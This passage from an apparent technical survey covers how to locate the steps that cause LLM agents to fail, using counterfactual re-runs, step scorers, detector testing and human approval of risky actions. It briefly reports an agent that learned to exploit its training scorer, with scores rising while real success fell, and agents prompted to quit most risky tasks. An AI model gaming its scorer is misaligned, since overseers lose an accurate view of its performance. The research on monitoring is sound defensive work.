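Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. The formula is unreliable when n is very small, though. With four runs per arm, an exact test finds a significant difference only if all four succeed in one arm and all four fail in the other. For the two flights, that would happen 27% of the time. Ten runs per arm would detect the difference about 84% of the time.

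Canale and Soulis used only five runs per arm, which is enough to estimate an average over 62 failures but too few to judge a single step. In one of their examples, an agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Correcting the email led to five successes out of five, compared with one out of five for the placebo, which is barely significant (p = 0.048). Another model's correction, nine steps earlier, had the agent look up an order. That led to three successes compared with none, which is not significant (p ≈ 0.17).

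A non-significant result doesn't show that a step was harmless, because even with 91 runs per arm, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points either way.

### Why not test every step?

Testing every step of a 40-step log for a 20-point effect would take 40 × 2 × 91 = 7,280 runs, or about 1,200 hours at ten minutes each. A faster model might not help much. *STEP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that agents operating a computer spent most of their time waiting for the environment.

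Even if no step mattered, 40 tests at the 5% level would produce two false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one would be 87% if the tests were independent. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests (the *Bonferroni correction*) keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it raises the number of runs needed to about 190 per arm, or 15,300 in total.

Picking the step with the largest measured effect tends to exaggerate that effect. Suppose none of the 40 steps matters and the agent always has a 50% chance of success. With 91 runs per arm, the step that looks most harmful will appear to lower the success rate by about 16 points on average. Requiring statistical significance exaggerates real effects too. If a step lowers success from 70% to 60%, a test of this size will reach significance only when the measured difference is about 14 points or more, so every significant result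 will overstate the harm.

It is therefore best to work in this order:

1. Read the log and pick a few suspects.
2. Test only those. For three suspects, with the 5% divided by three, looking for 20-point effects takes about 121 runs per arm, or 726 in total.
3. Repeat the comparison for the step with the largest effect, using new runs, and report the second result. At 91 runs per arm, this adds 182 runs.

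The total is 908 runs, an eighth of the number needed to test every step once. The investigator should set the number of runs beforehand, because checking the results after each run and stopping as soon as they become significant produces many more false alarms.

### Testing an explanation of the failure

Several automated methods test an explanation of a failure by applying the fix it suggests. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to read logs of failed runs, mainly from Magentic-One, and propose what went wrong. It then edited the plan or an instruction at that point and had the agents continue from there. On two sets of Magentic-One tasks, this turned 18% and 28% of failures into successes.

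The tests confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the explanations and left the rest unresolved. A repeated failure counts against an explanation only if the agents followed the edited instruction. If they ignored it, the explanation remains untested.

Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could repair the same failure. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy could fix the run, and so could correcting the refund. A successful repair therefore shows that changing that step helps, but not that the failure began there. The same limitation applies to *CausalFlow* (2026), which replaces one step at a time, reruns the rest of the task, and looks for replacements that turn failure into success.

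### A study that tested every step

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, did test every step, though they asked where help would be useful rather than which steps did harm. They used two models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. Each attempted 258 tasks in AppWorld, 274 household chores in ALFWorld and 400 purchases in WebShop, a simulated online store, for a total of 1,864 runs. After every step except the last, the researchers gave the agent one of four kinds of help and let it finish the task:

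- *Reflection:* the agent's own model wrote down what it had achieved and what was missing.
- *Critic feedback:* a critic checked the work in a copy of the environment and suggested a corrected next action if it found a problem.
- *A stronger model:* DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the next action.
- *Memory-based guidance:* an adviser compared the run with a list of common failures from other tasks and suggested what to do next.

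This took about 82,000 continuations, one for each combination of step and type of help. One run isn't enough to establish the effect at a single step, but the averages are informative.

In AppWorld, all four kinds of help, when given at a random step, lowered the average score of runs that had originally succeeded, by up to 14 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen. Some of this drop is probably chance, because a successful run can only stay the same or get worse when repeated. But helping in every AppWorld run, successful or not, lowered Qwen's overall success rate by 9.9 points. In ALFWorld, helping in every run raised Qwen's success rate from 52.5% to 69.0%.

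The researchers also calculated 14 measures of how uncertain the model was at each step, most of them from the probabilities it gave to the words it wrote. Together, they were moderately good at identifying runs that would fail, with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation).

Measures of the model's uncertainty poorly predicted which steps would benefit from help. The best measure, which came from asking the model whether its own step was correct, had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of memory-based guidance across the steps of a typical failed run. For every measure, the correlation was negative in at least a quarter of the runs. The four kinds of help also worked best at different steps, with correlations between them of only 0.02 to 0.19.

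In runs that could be rescued, help worked best in the middle of the run, whereas a judge usually placed the first error in the last third. Help also gained less after a step that the judge considered wrong than after a correct one. This may be partly because some errors can't be undone. Advice given after the $620 purchase can do little, even though the purchase did the damage. The value of helping after a step is therefore different from the harm the step did, which can only be measured by replacing the step.

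Li and colleagues then trained a program on these results to decide whether, and at which step, to give memory-based guidance in a run. To see how much of the improvement came from the guidance, they also restarted runs at the same steps without it. The table shows the results when the program could look at a finished run and go back to an earlier step.

| Test | Model | Success without help | Success with help | Gain (points) | Gain beyond restarting alone |
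|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Gemma | 69.0% | 73.4% | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| AppWorld | Qwen | 65.5% | 66.5% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 74.5% | 85.2% | 10.7 | 5.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 52.5% | 78.4% | 25.9 | 17.3 |

Restarting alone accounted for more than half of Gemma's gain in ALFWorld and a third of Qwen's, but it did not help in AppWorld. Without a restart-only control, the guidance would have looked about twice as useful to Gemma in ALFWorld as it was.

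### Restoring the state

All these comparisons assume that the software can restore everything that affects the rest of the run. Copying the files and databases is often not enough.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. They used a fixed program instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. The restored copies were identical to the saved states, and copies of the same state all behaved the same way. But they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

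The saved states didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when tools failed. Saving that position too removed every difference. Comparing the copies with one another would have missed the problem, so a check has to compare a restored copy with the original run, or with one rebuilt by repeating the earlier steps.

The final scores never differed in these tests. An investigator measuring a success rate needs the restored environment to give each random event the right chance of happening, but it doesn't have to repeat the same events. Repeating them can give the wrong rate. Suppose the saved copy of the booking site already fixes whether a discount exists that would rescue the $620 trip. The agent finds such a discount a third of the time, so it will succeed about 33% of the time from a copy with the discount and never from a copy without it. Neither figure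 is the 20% the investigator wants, and adding runs from the same copy won't help. The software has to randomly determine again, in each run, whether the discount exists.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-ran the recorded code from 71 failed AppWorld runs and checked whether the printed output, database changes and test results all matched the original. With their reconstruction of the original settings, 42 runs matched. When they also reset the random numbers before each interaction, 68 did. Most mismatches were in the expiry times of login tokens, and when they ignored the printed output, 66 runs matched without the resets. But a live agent could react to a changed message, so ignoring the output is safe only when the remaining actions are fixed.

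Long runs were harder to restore. Only 4 of the 24 runs with at least 20 interactions passed the full check with the original settings, but 21 passed after the random numbers were reset. An investigator who tests only the runs that restore easily will therefore learn mostly about short tasks.

Even a state that passes every check can be wrong. In one case, Liu and Lu produced two copies with matching output, databases and test results but different login tokens. After they logged out, a request with an earlier token worked in one copy and failed in the other.

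### Live services and simulators

On a real booking site, 91 re-runs could mean buying 91 flights, so the investigator needs a test version of the site, a simulator, or recorded responses. Recorded responses work up to the suspect step. Luan and colleagues return the recorded result of each request as long as the request matches the original, and switch to live services at the chosen step. After that step, recordings are of little use, because a different action can lead to requests that the agent didn't make in the original run. The investigator then has to reset or isolate the live services between runs. Shah's method excludes tools with real side effects.

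A simulator avoids real purchases but can misestimate a step's effect. For example, if its hotel gives discounts too often, buying the $620 flight will look almost harmless. The investigator can compare the simulated discount rate with past logs, then vary it to see whether the conclusion changes. If the success rate after the $480 flight is 90%, buying the $620 flight would stop being a reversal only if success after it also reached 90%. That is so far from the 20% success rate after the $620 flight that even a rough simulator could show whether the purchase was a reversal. A step that lowers the success rate by only five percentage points would need a much more accurate simulator.

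The model may also change during the experiment. Canale and Soulis note that companies update the models they host, and Shah notes that a hosted model can give different answers to the same input even at its least random setting. The investigator should alternate between the two arms instead of finishing one before starting the other, so that an update affects both equally.

### Histories the agent would not have written

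Replacing an action also changes the history the agent reads. Suppose the agent wrote that it preferred the $620 flight for its departure time, and the software then makes it buy the $480 flight. The agent may notice the contradiction and try to rebook, which it would not have done if it had chosen the cheaper flight itself.

Who seems to have taken the action also matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that presented models with the same wrong claim either as their own thought or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it did not appear to be their own. Presenting an alternative action as advice from a supervisor could similarly change the agent's behaviour, whatever the action is.

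The simplest remedy is to let the agent choose again until it picks the alternative, and keep the reasoning it wrote for that choice. The travel agent picks the $480 flight 70% of the time, so this would take only one or two attempts. If the agent almost never chooses the alternative, the investigator can at least introduce both actions with the same wording and format.

The agent's history also has to match the state of its environment. If the software changes the log to say that the agent bought the $480 flight but leaves $380 in the account, the resulting situation could not have occurred. Conversations have a related problem. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's earlier replies and then repeats the user's recorded messages. The user wrote those messages after reading the original reply, so they may not make sense after a large change.

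An evaluator can also replace the state and keep the task the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's *ChainSWE* tests coding agents on fixing several bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the software was reset to a correct version each time, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from earlier work. This kind of comparison shows how much damage earlier steps did in total, but not which steps caused it.

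### Steps that do harm only together

Testing one step at a time can give misleading results when several steps combine, as with the travel agent's bag and seat upgrade. The table shows the total cost with different extras added to the $930 trip, assuming nothing else changes.

| Price of the extras | Both | Bag only | Seat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag $40, seat $50 | $1,020 | $970 | $980 | $930 |
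| Bag $80, seat $80 | $1,090 | $1,010 | $1,010 | $930 |

Tested alone, each of the cheaper extras seems fully responsible for the failure, and each of the $80 extras seems harmless.

Shah divides the blame using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory. It adds the suspect steps one at a time, in every order, and averages the harm each one causes when added. The second extra added causes the failure when the extras are the cheaper ones, and the first does when they are the $80 ones. Each extra is first in half of the orders, so it gets half of the blame in both cases. The shares are fair, but they don't show that the traveller has to give up one extra in the first case and both in the second. The investigator should therefore also report the success rate for each combination.

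The number of combinations doubles with each suspect, from four for two steps to 1,024 for ten. Shah limits the number of runs by sampling some of the orders. In a simulated example where two steps caused a failure only together, the method gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to 0.89, close to the correct total of 0.91. He tested it only on small artificial models with known causes, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown. For a typical audit, using the log to find steps that draw on the same budget or depend on the same condition, and testing only those together, takes fewer runs.

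## Scoring steps with a model and testing the scorer

Re-runs can measure how much harm a few suspect steps did, but few developers can afford hundreds of runs for every log. A cheaper substitute is a *step scorer*, a model that reads a log up to a given step and outputs a number for that step. Researchers usually call it a *process reward model*, because many use its scores as process rewards in training. An investigator can also use the scores to search finished logs for reversals or to watch an agent while it works.

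### What the scorer learned to reward

A reversal raises the progress score by definition, so a scorer that rewards visible progress will rate it highly. A scorer trained to predict final success can rate the $620 flight below the $480 one, because most runs with the expensive flight ended in failure. This works only if the training runs include both purchases, the final check covers the budget, and the scorer's input includes the fares. The runs should also come from the agent under investigation.

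Scorers built for other purposes can approve wrong steps and penalise useful ones. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, tried general-purpose scorers on agents that analyse data. In one run, the agent said it had drawn a risk zone on a map, but the zone wasn't there. The code had run without an error, and the scorer marked the step correct. In another, the agent guessed a wrong name in a data file and got an error message, which is a normal way to learn what a file contains. The scorers often gave such steps low marks even when the run ended with the right answer. They would probably also give low marks to reversals and detours.

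Qiu and colleagues built DataPRM, a scorer that can run code to inspect an agent's results. It gives 1 to a correct step, 0.5 to an error the agent can still correct, and 0 to one it can't. They tested it on DABStep, a set of data analysis questions, by having an agent produce 16 solutions to each question and the scorer pick one. DataPRM's picks were right 40.9% of the time, compared with 38.0% for the most common answer and 29.1% for the picks of a mathematics scorer 18 times as large. The mathematics scorer was right more often (31.3%) when it picked from only eight solutions, so the extra solutions mostly gave it more chances to pick a wrong one.

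### AgentPRM: promise and progress

AgentPRM, the scorer that Xi and colleagues developed, predicts the chance of success after each action, which they call the action's *promise*. They also train it to get the change from one action to the next right, which they call *progress*. If M_t is the scorer's output for the action at step t and Q̂_t is the training label, the error to minimize is the average over all steps of

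½(M_t − Q̂_t)² + β[(M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_{t−1})]²,

with β set to 1.

Suppose the labels for two consecutive actions are 0.69 and 0.20. One scorer outputs 0.79 and 0.30, and another outputs 0.59 and 0.30. Every output is off by 0.1, so the first term penalizes both scorers equally. The first scorer reproduces the drop of 0.49 exactly, but the second gives a drop of only 0.29. The second term penalizes only the second scorer, which suits an investigator looking for sudden drops.

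The same term should help with detours. Opening the login page before posting a comment raises the chance of success, so the change in the score should be positive.

The labels come from 16 runs of each task. The last action's label is the run's actual result. For earlier actions, Xi and colleagues use

Q̂_t = M_{t−1} + Σ_k (γλ)^k δ_{t+k}, where δ_t = r_t + γM_t − M_{t−1}.

Here r_t is the reward at step t, which is zero until the end, and δ_t is how much the scorer's estimate changed at that step. The sum runs from step t to the end of the run. With γ at 1 and λ at 0.95, the final result has full weight in the label for the last step but only about 36% in the label for a step 20 steps earlier. The rest of that earlier label comes from the scorer's current estimates, so errors in them matter more in long runs. The tests used short runs, with limits of 6 to 20 rounds.

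Xi and colleagues tested the scorer by using it to guide an agent's search. At each step, the search tried several actions from each partial run and kept the partial runs with the highest scores. In WebShop, with a 3-billion-parameter model and the largest search, the agent succeeded 76.0% of the time with AgentPRM, 57.0% with a scorer of final outcomes, and 54.5% with a scorer trained to give each step its run's final reward. In BabyAI, a grid world, the results were much closer, at 89.8%, 83.7% and 89.1% in the same order. Removing the progress term made results worse. These tests show that AgentPRM helps an agent choose actions, but they don't measure how often it identifies a harmful step.

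### Progress Advantage: scores from post-training

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, obtain step scores without training a scorer. Developers usually build a language model in stages, and one of the later stages is reinforcement learning. That stage typically limits how far the model can move from an earlier *reference model*. Under the best policy for this kind of training, the probability of action a in state s is

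π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp(A(s,a)/β),

where π_ref is the reference model's probability, A is the advantage and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away. Taking logarithms gives the score, which Oh and colleagues call the *progress advantage*:

A(s,a) = β log[π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)].

Suppose the reference model buys the cheap $480 flight 40% of the time and the trained model buys it 70% of the time. With β at 1, buying the cheap flight scores log(0.7/0.4) = +0.56. The probability of buying the expensive flight falls from 60% to 30%, so that step scores log(0.3/0.6) = −0.69. The negative score suggests that buying the expensive flight led to less reward in training.

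Oh and colleagues prove that the formula holds even when tools and users respond unpredictably. In that case, the same ratio would not give the reward itself.

It reveals the advantage under whatever reward the developer used in post-training. If that reward counted bookings and ignored budgets, the $620 flight could get a positive score. The proof also assumes that training reached the best policy, which outsiders can rarely check. The investigator needs both models' probabilities, which companies with closed models seldom provide, but can instead use a different, open model as the scorer. Gemma4-4B predicted the success of two other models' runs in an airline customer-service test with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73.

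The formula scores individual tokens, so the investigator must combine the token scores into one score for the step. The best way to combine them varied between models and uses, and Oh and colleagues chose the best one for each task in their main results. They report that a single fixed rule for combining scores also beat the rival methods.

Across four sets of agent tasks, using the score to pick one of eight runs gave a success rate of 38.8% with Gemma4-4B, compared with 33.1% for a run picked at random. With Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 62.1% and 54.7%. But on AgentDojo, one of the four sets, a single run that always used the model's most likely next token did better than the runs picked by score, for both models.

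In a controlled experiment, Oh and colleagues trained a small model on two puzzle games, so they knew the true reference model. In Sokoban, where moves have fixed results, they used the score to choose one of 128 runs of each puzzle. When they used the true reference, the chosen run was always successful. When they used an earlier version of the model as the reference, the success rate was only 4.1 percentage points higher than with random choice. Developers rarely publish every intermediate version, so the true reference may be unavailable in practice.

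In FrozenLake, where a move works as intended only 80% of the time, all the references helped about equally but fell far short of always picking a successful attempt. One would expect this from a score that measures the quality of choices and ignores luck. Such a score is worse for picking successful attempts, but an investigator needs one to separate mistakes from bad luck.

### Divergent Paths: comparing a run with earlier runs

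If an agent has already attempted the same task several times, a scorer can ask whether the current run looks more like the successes or the failures. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, built a scorer called Precog-RM that does this. A standard text encoder turns each action and each observation into a list of numbers. A small neural network then combines them into a single point for the whole run. The average point of the earlier successes is the success prototype, and the average point of the earlier failures is the failure prototype. If the current run lies at distance d_s from the first and d_f from the second, its estimated chance of success is

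exp(−d_s) / [exp(−d_s) + exp(−d_f)].

Suppose a travel run starts at a distance of 1 from the success prototype and 2 from the failure prototype, which gives it an estimated 73% chance of success. If the agent buys the $620 flight and the distances become 2 and 1, the estimate falls to 27%.

The network is trained using the final result of each run. In each round, the program draws a few labelled runs of one task to form the prototypes, then adjusts the network to predict the results of other runs of that task. A new task requires some labelled runs but no further training.

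Gill and colleagues tested the scorer only on tasks that were absent from its training data and that the agent sometimes completed and sometimes failed. With about 33 labelled runs per task, the AUROC was 0.93 to 0.95 for customer service, 0.87 to 0.92 for calling software functions, and 0.78 to 0.87 for simulated medical cases. The scorer transferred fairly well to runs by other models, but it did no better than an untrained network on a kind of work absent from its training.

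A version of the scorer for unfinished runs could stop a run once it was confident of the result. At a confidence threshold of 90%, it stopped 45% of the customer-service runs and was right about 84% of those. It was overconfident, since a well-calibrated scorer would have been right at least 90% of the time.

Precog-RM predicts how a run will end, so a drop in its estimate shows when the run began to resemble failed runs, which may be later than the step that caused the problem. It also ignores the order of steps by design, which is a weakness when order matters, as when an agent wipes a disk before checking the copy. Methods that used the order did better than Precog-RM in only one test, where the best of them reached an AUROC of 0.95 and Precog-RM reached 0.87.

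### Which steps to flag

With a progress score and an estimate of V, the investigator can flag every step where progress rises and V falls. Scorers are noisy, so the fall in V should exceed some margin, such as 0.1, which the investigator sets using logs with known answers.

This rule doesn't flag detours, which don't raise the progress score, or searches that only reveal bad news. It still flags sound purchases that reveal bad news, such as buying the $480 flight when an unforeseeable $90 charge appears at payment. In that case, progress rises to 1/3 and V falls, say from 0.69 to 0.30.

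The investigator can separate the effect of an action from the information its result reveals by scoring the action before the scorer sees the result. The change from V, the score before the agent acted, to this score is the advantage. Any further change once the scorer sees the result comes from the new information.

| Step | Progress score | V before | Action chosen, result hidden | Result shown | Verdict |
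|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the $620 flight | Rises | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Flag |
| Buy the $480 flight, hidden $90 charge | Rises | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Flag, then clear as bad news |
| Sort the fares | Unchanged | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Don't flag |
| Find that the hotel costs $450 | Unchanged | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 | Don't flag |

AgentPRM can score an action with the result hidden, but subtracting the previous action's score would also capture the effect of any information that arrived between the two actions. It is better to subtract the average score of several actions the agent might take at the same point. To get this average, the investigator gives the agent the same history ten times and scores the ten actions it proposes, without carrying any out. If seven proposals are for the cheap flight and three for the expensive one, the average is 0.69.

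Progress Advantage doesn't need this baseline because it already compares an action with the alternatives. Precog-RM takes each action and its result together as input, so it can't separate the two.

### How accurate scorers are on tool use

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested scorers on 984 decisions by agents that use tools. For each decision, the scorer saw the history and had to pick the correct action over a plausible wrong one. Guessing would be right half the time. The columns are the four sets of tasks the decisions came from.

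| Scorer | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Llemma-7b-prm, a mathematics scorer | 41.5% | 64.1% | 45.0% | 60.8% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |
| ToolPRM-GRPO, trained from Qwen3-4B | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

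A small model that did no better than guessing became the most accurate scorer on average after training on tool use. Its training data came from BFCL and ToolSandbox, so its results on GTA and ToolTalk are better evidence that its training generalized. When Li and colleagues used scorers to choose among eight runs, scorers with less than 50% accuracy often made the agent's results worse.

The BFCL column is hard to explain because GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the wrong action more than half the time, even though both had served on the three-model panel that checked the labels. In one BFCL example, the wrong action copies files by giving their full paths, which the tool doesn't allow, and the right one changes directory first. A scorer that misses such restrictions would do badly, but the labels may also be less reliable on BFCL.

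Picking the better of two actions is easier than finding a reversal in a log, which contains only the action the agent took and no alternative to compare it with. Also, most of the wrong actions in ToolPRMBench were errors such as using the wrong tool or the wrong input, while a reversal such as buying the $620 flight can use the right tool correctly.

Later tests confirm that accuracy depends on the kind of task. Oh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 predict whether customer-service runs would succeed. Claude's AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 across four agents on retail tasks, and from 0.52 to 0.73 across the same agents on airline tasks. Progress Advantage scored 0.66 to 0.72 on retail and 0.72 to 0.87 on airline. Neither method was consistently better, and the airline results come from only 50 tasks.

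### Labels from re-runs, models and people

A scorer can't be much better than its labels. Continuing the task repeatedly from each step is the only labelling method that measures V directly, but the label also depends on how the results are combined. In their comparison method, Xi and colleagues continued the task 16 times from each step and labelled the step 1 if any attempt succeeded. After the $620 flight, at least one of 16 attempts would succeed 97% of the time, so the step would almost always be labelled 1 despite the reversal. Averaging the 16 results would instead give about 0.20, give or take 0.10.

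Xi and colleagues found that their own labels gave better results than this method in all three comparisons and used roughly a third to two-thirds as many tokens. Part of that advantage may come from the any-success rule, so the comparisons don't show that averaging over continuations would also do worse.

Choudhury's method collects many complete runs and finds those in which the agent took the same action after the same history. The label Q̂(s, a) is the average reward that followed, with later rewards discounted. This doesn't require restoring earlier states, but identical histories must recur. They do in ALFWorld, where the commands are short, but almost every history on a live booking site would be unique.

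A model judge costs much less. Qiu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 label steps as correct, correctable or irrecoverable. On 100 steps checked by hand, it matched the human label 86% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.83. Li and colleagues compared their three-model panel with people on another 100 examples and found 96% agreement. People don't always agree with one another either, and the two experts in the study by Fan and colleagues sometimes disagreed.

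These figures measure whether a judge and a person agree that a step was correct. Both might approve the $620 flight because it is a valid booking, even though only 20% of continuations from that step would succeed. An investigator can check for this by having people and the judge label the same 50 steps, then running continuations from each one. If people and the judge approve steps from which continuations rarely succeed, they are missing reversals. Rejecting steps from which continuations often succeed suggests that they are penalizing detours.

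### Testing a detector with planted reversals

A detector is a scorer with a rule for when to flag a step. Testing one requires cases with known answers. A simple way to make them is to restore a saved state, have the agent take a harmful action that completes a sub-goal, and confirm with re-runs that the action lowers its chance of completing the task. The myopic traps in knowledge graphs can also serve as test cases if the tempting action completes a sub-goal.

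The controls matter as much as the planted cases, because a detector that flags every purchase would catch every bad one.

| Test case | Flag the step? | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the $620 flight with a $1,000 budget | Yes | The detector only sees a completed booking |
| Buys the same flight with a $1,200 budget | No | It reacts to high prices |
| Buys the $620 flight, then gets a discount and succeeds | Yes | It judges the step by the final result |
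| Cancels the $620 flight for a $50 fee and buys the cheap one | No | It penalizes undone work |
| Buys the $480 flight and is hit by an unforeseeable charge | No | It blames the agent for bad news |

The detector also needs testing on the agent's own reversals, because models detect planted errors much more easily than natural ones. Li and colleagues had a similar problem when training their scorers. Inserting wrong actions into correct runs raised accuracy by more than 22% in relative terms on GTA but hardly helped on ToolTalk.

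The investigator should hold out whole tasks for the test. If steps from one task appear in both the training and test sets, the scorer can rely on features of the task instead of the quality of the step. Li and colleagues kept all examples from the same instruction together for this reason. Two of their three trained scorers still lost accuracy on sets of tasks they hadn't been trained on, so the held-out tasks should resemble those the detector will be used on. The investigator should set the flagging margin before looking at the test results.

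About 60 reversals are enough to estimate an 80% detection rate to within 10 percentage points. Estimating a 10% false-alarm rate to within 2 points takes about 860 harmless steps, and more if many come from the same runs.

A scorer that helped train an agent is poorly suited to auditing it, because the agent may have learned to exploit the scorer. In Choudhury's experiment, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% while its scores kept rising. He also tried several scorers trained on different parts of the data, but their scores all rose too, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

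### How many flags are right

Suppose 5% of steps are reversals, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the other steps. In 1,000 steps, it flags 40 of the 50 reversals and 95 of the 950 other steps. Only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct.

The detector is still useful. A flagged step is about six times as likely to be a reversal as a step picked at random, and only 10 of the 865 unflagged steps are reversals. But most flags are wrong because harmless steps far outnumber reversals. If reversals are rarer, an even larger share of flags will be wrong.

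| Share of steps that are reversals | Harmless steps wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 2% | 68% |
| 1% | 10% | 7% |
| 1% | 2% | 29% |

In each row, the detector catches 80% of reversals. Catching all of them would raise the 30% to only 34%, so reducing false alarms from 10% to 2% helps far more.

The progress score can be used to reduce false alarms with little extra computation. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 steps raise it. By definition, these include all 50 reversals. If the detector runs only on these steps and keeps the same error rates, it flags 40 reversals and 15 harmless steps, so 73% of its flags are right. This result depends on good sub-goal checks, because the detector will miss any reversal that the checks fail to count as progress.

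### Stopping the agent, asking a person or marking the log

With only 30% of flags right, stopping the agent at every flag would be a bad policy because it would stop nearly every run. A 40-step run with two reversals has 38 other steps, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among them is 98%. Interruptions that let the agent continue can also do harm, as help at random steps did in Li, Duan and colleagues' AppWorld runs.

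Let p be the chance that a flag is right, L the loss that an interruption would prevent if it is, and C the cost of interrupting the agent for nothing. An interruption is worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × C.

If p is 0.3, the loss must exceed about 2.3 times the cost. Asking the traveller to confirm a $620 non-refundable flight takes a minute and could save the trip, so it easily passes this test. A flag on a refundable booking may not justify the interruption, because the agent can cancel the booking later. Marking the log takes so little effort that it makes sense for every flag.

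To prevent an irreversible purchase, the detector has to score the action before the software carries it out. AgentPRM and Progress Advantage can do that. Precog-RM scores an action only after its result is available, so it would flag a flight purchase after the agent had made it.

Stopping a run does less harm in training, where only data is lost. Gill and colleagues used Precog-RM to end training runs early, with the predicted result as each run's reward. A cautious setting saved 10.1% of the computation with no loss of performance. A more aggressive setting saved 47.3% but lowered the agent's success rate on test tasks from 35.0% to 31.9%.

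Another option is to let the agent decide when to stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues gave 12 models 144 risky tasks with simulated tools, such as bank accounts and smart locks. The instructions left out information that the agent needed to act safely. One version of the prompt told agents that they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. Another model then rated each run's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table shows how these ratings changed compared with a prompt that didn't mention quitting.

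| Model | Tasks it quit | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Average of all 12 models | – | +0.40 | −0.03 |

Merely telling agents that they could quit raised safety by only 0.17 on average. They needed to know when to do it.

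Quitting would probably reduce helpfulness more in ordinary work, where an agent that quit 72% of routine bookings would be useless. The loss was small here because the tasks were designed to go wrong and most models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with.

Bonagiri and colleagues also tested the agents' own judgement, not their response to a detector's flag. An agent may quit when it notices that an instruction is unclear, but a reversal looks like progress to the agent as well. The travel agent has no obvious reason to quit just before it completes a booking. An outside check can give it one by showing, before it pays, that the flight would leave too little money for the room and the pass. If the agent still tries to buy the ticket, the software can hold the payment until the traveller approves it.
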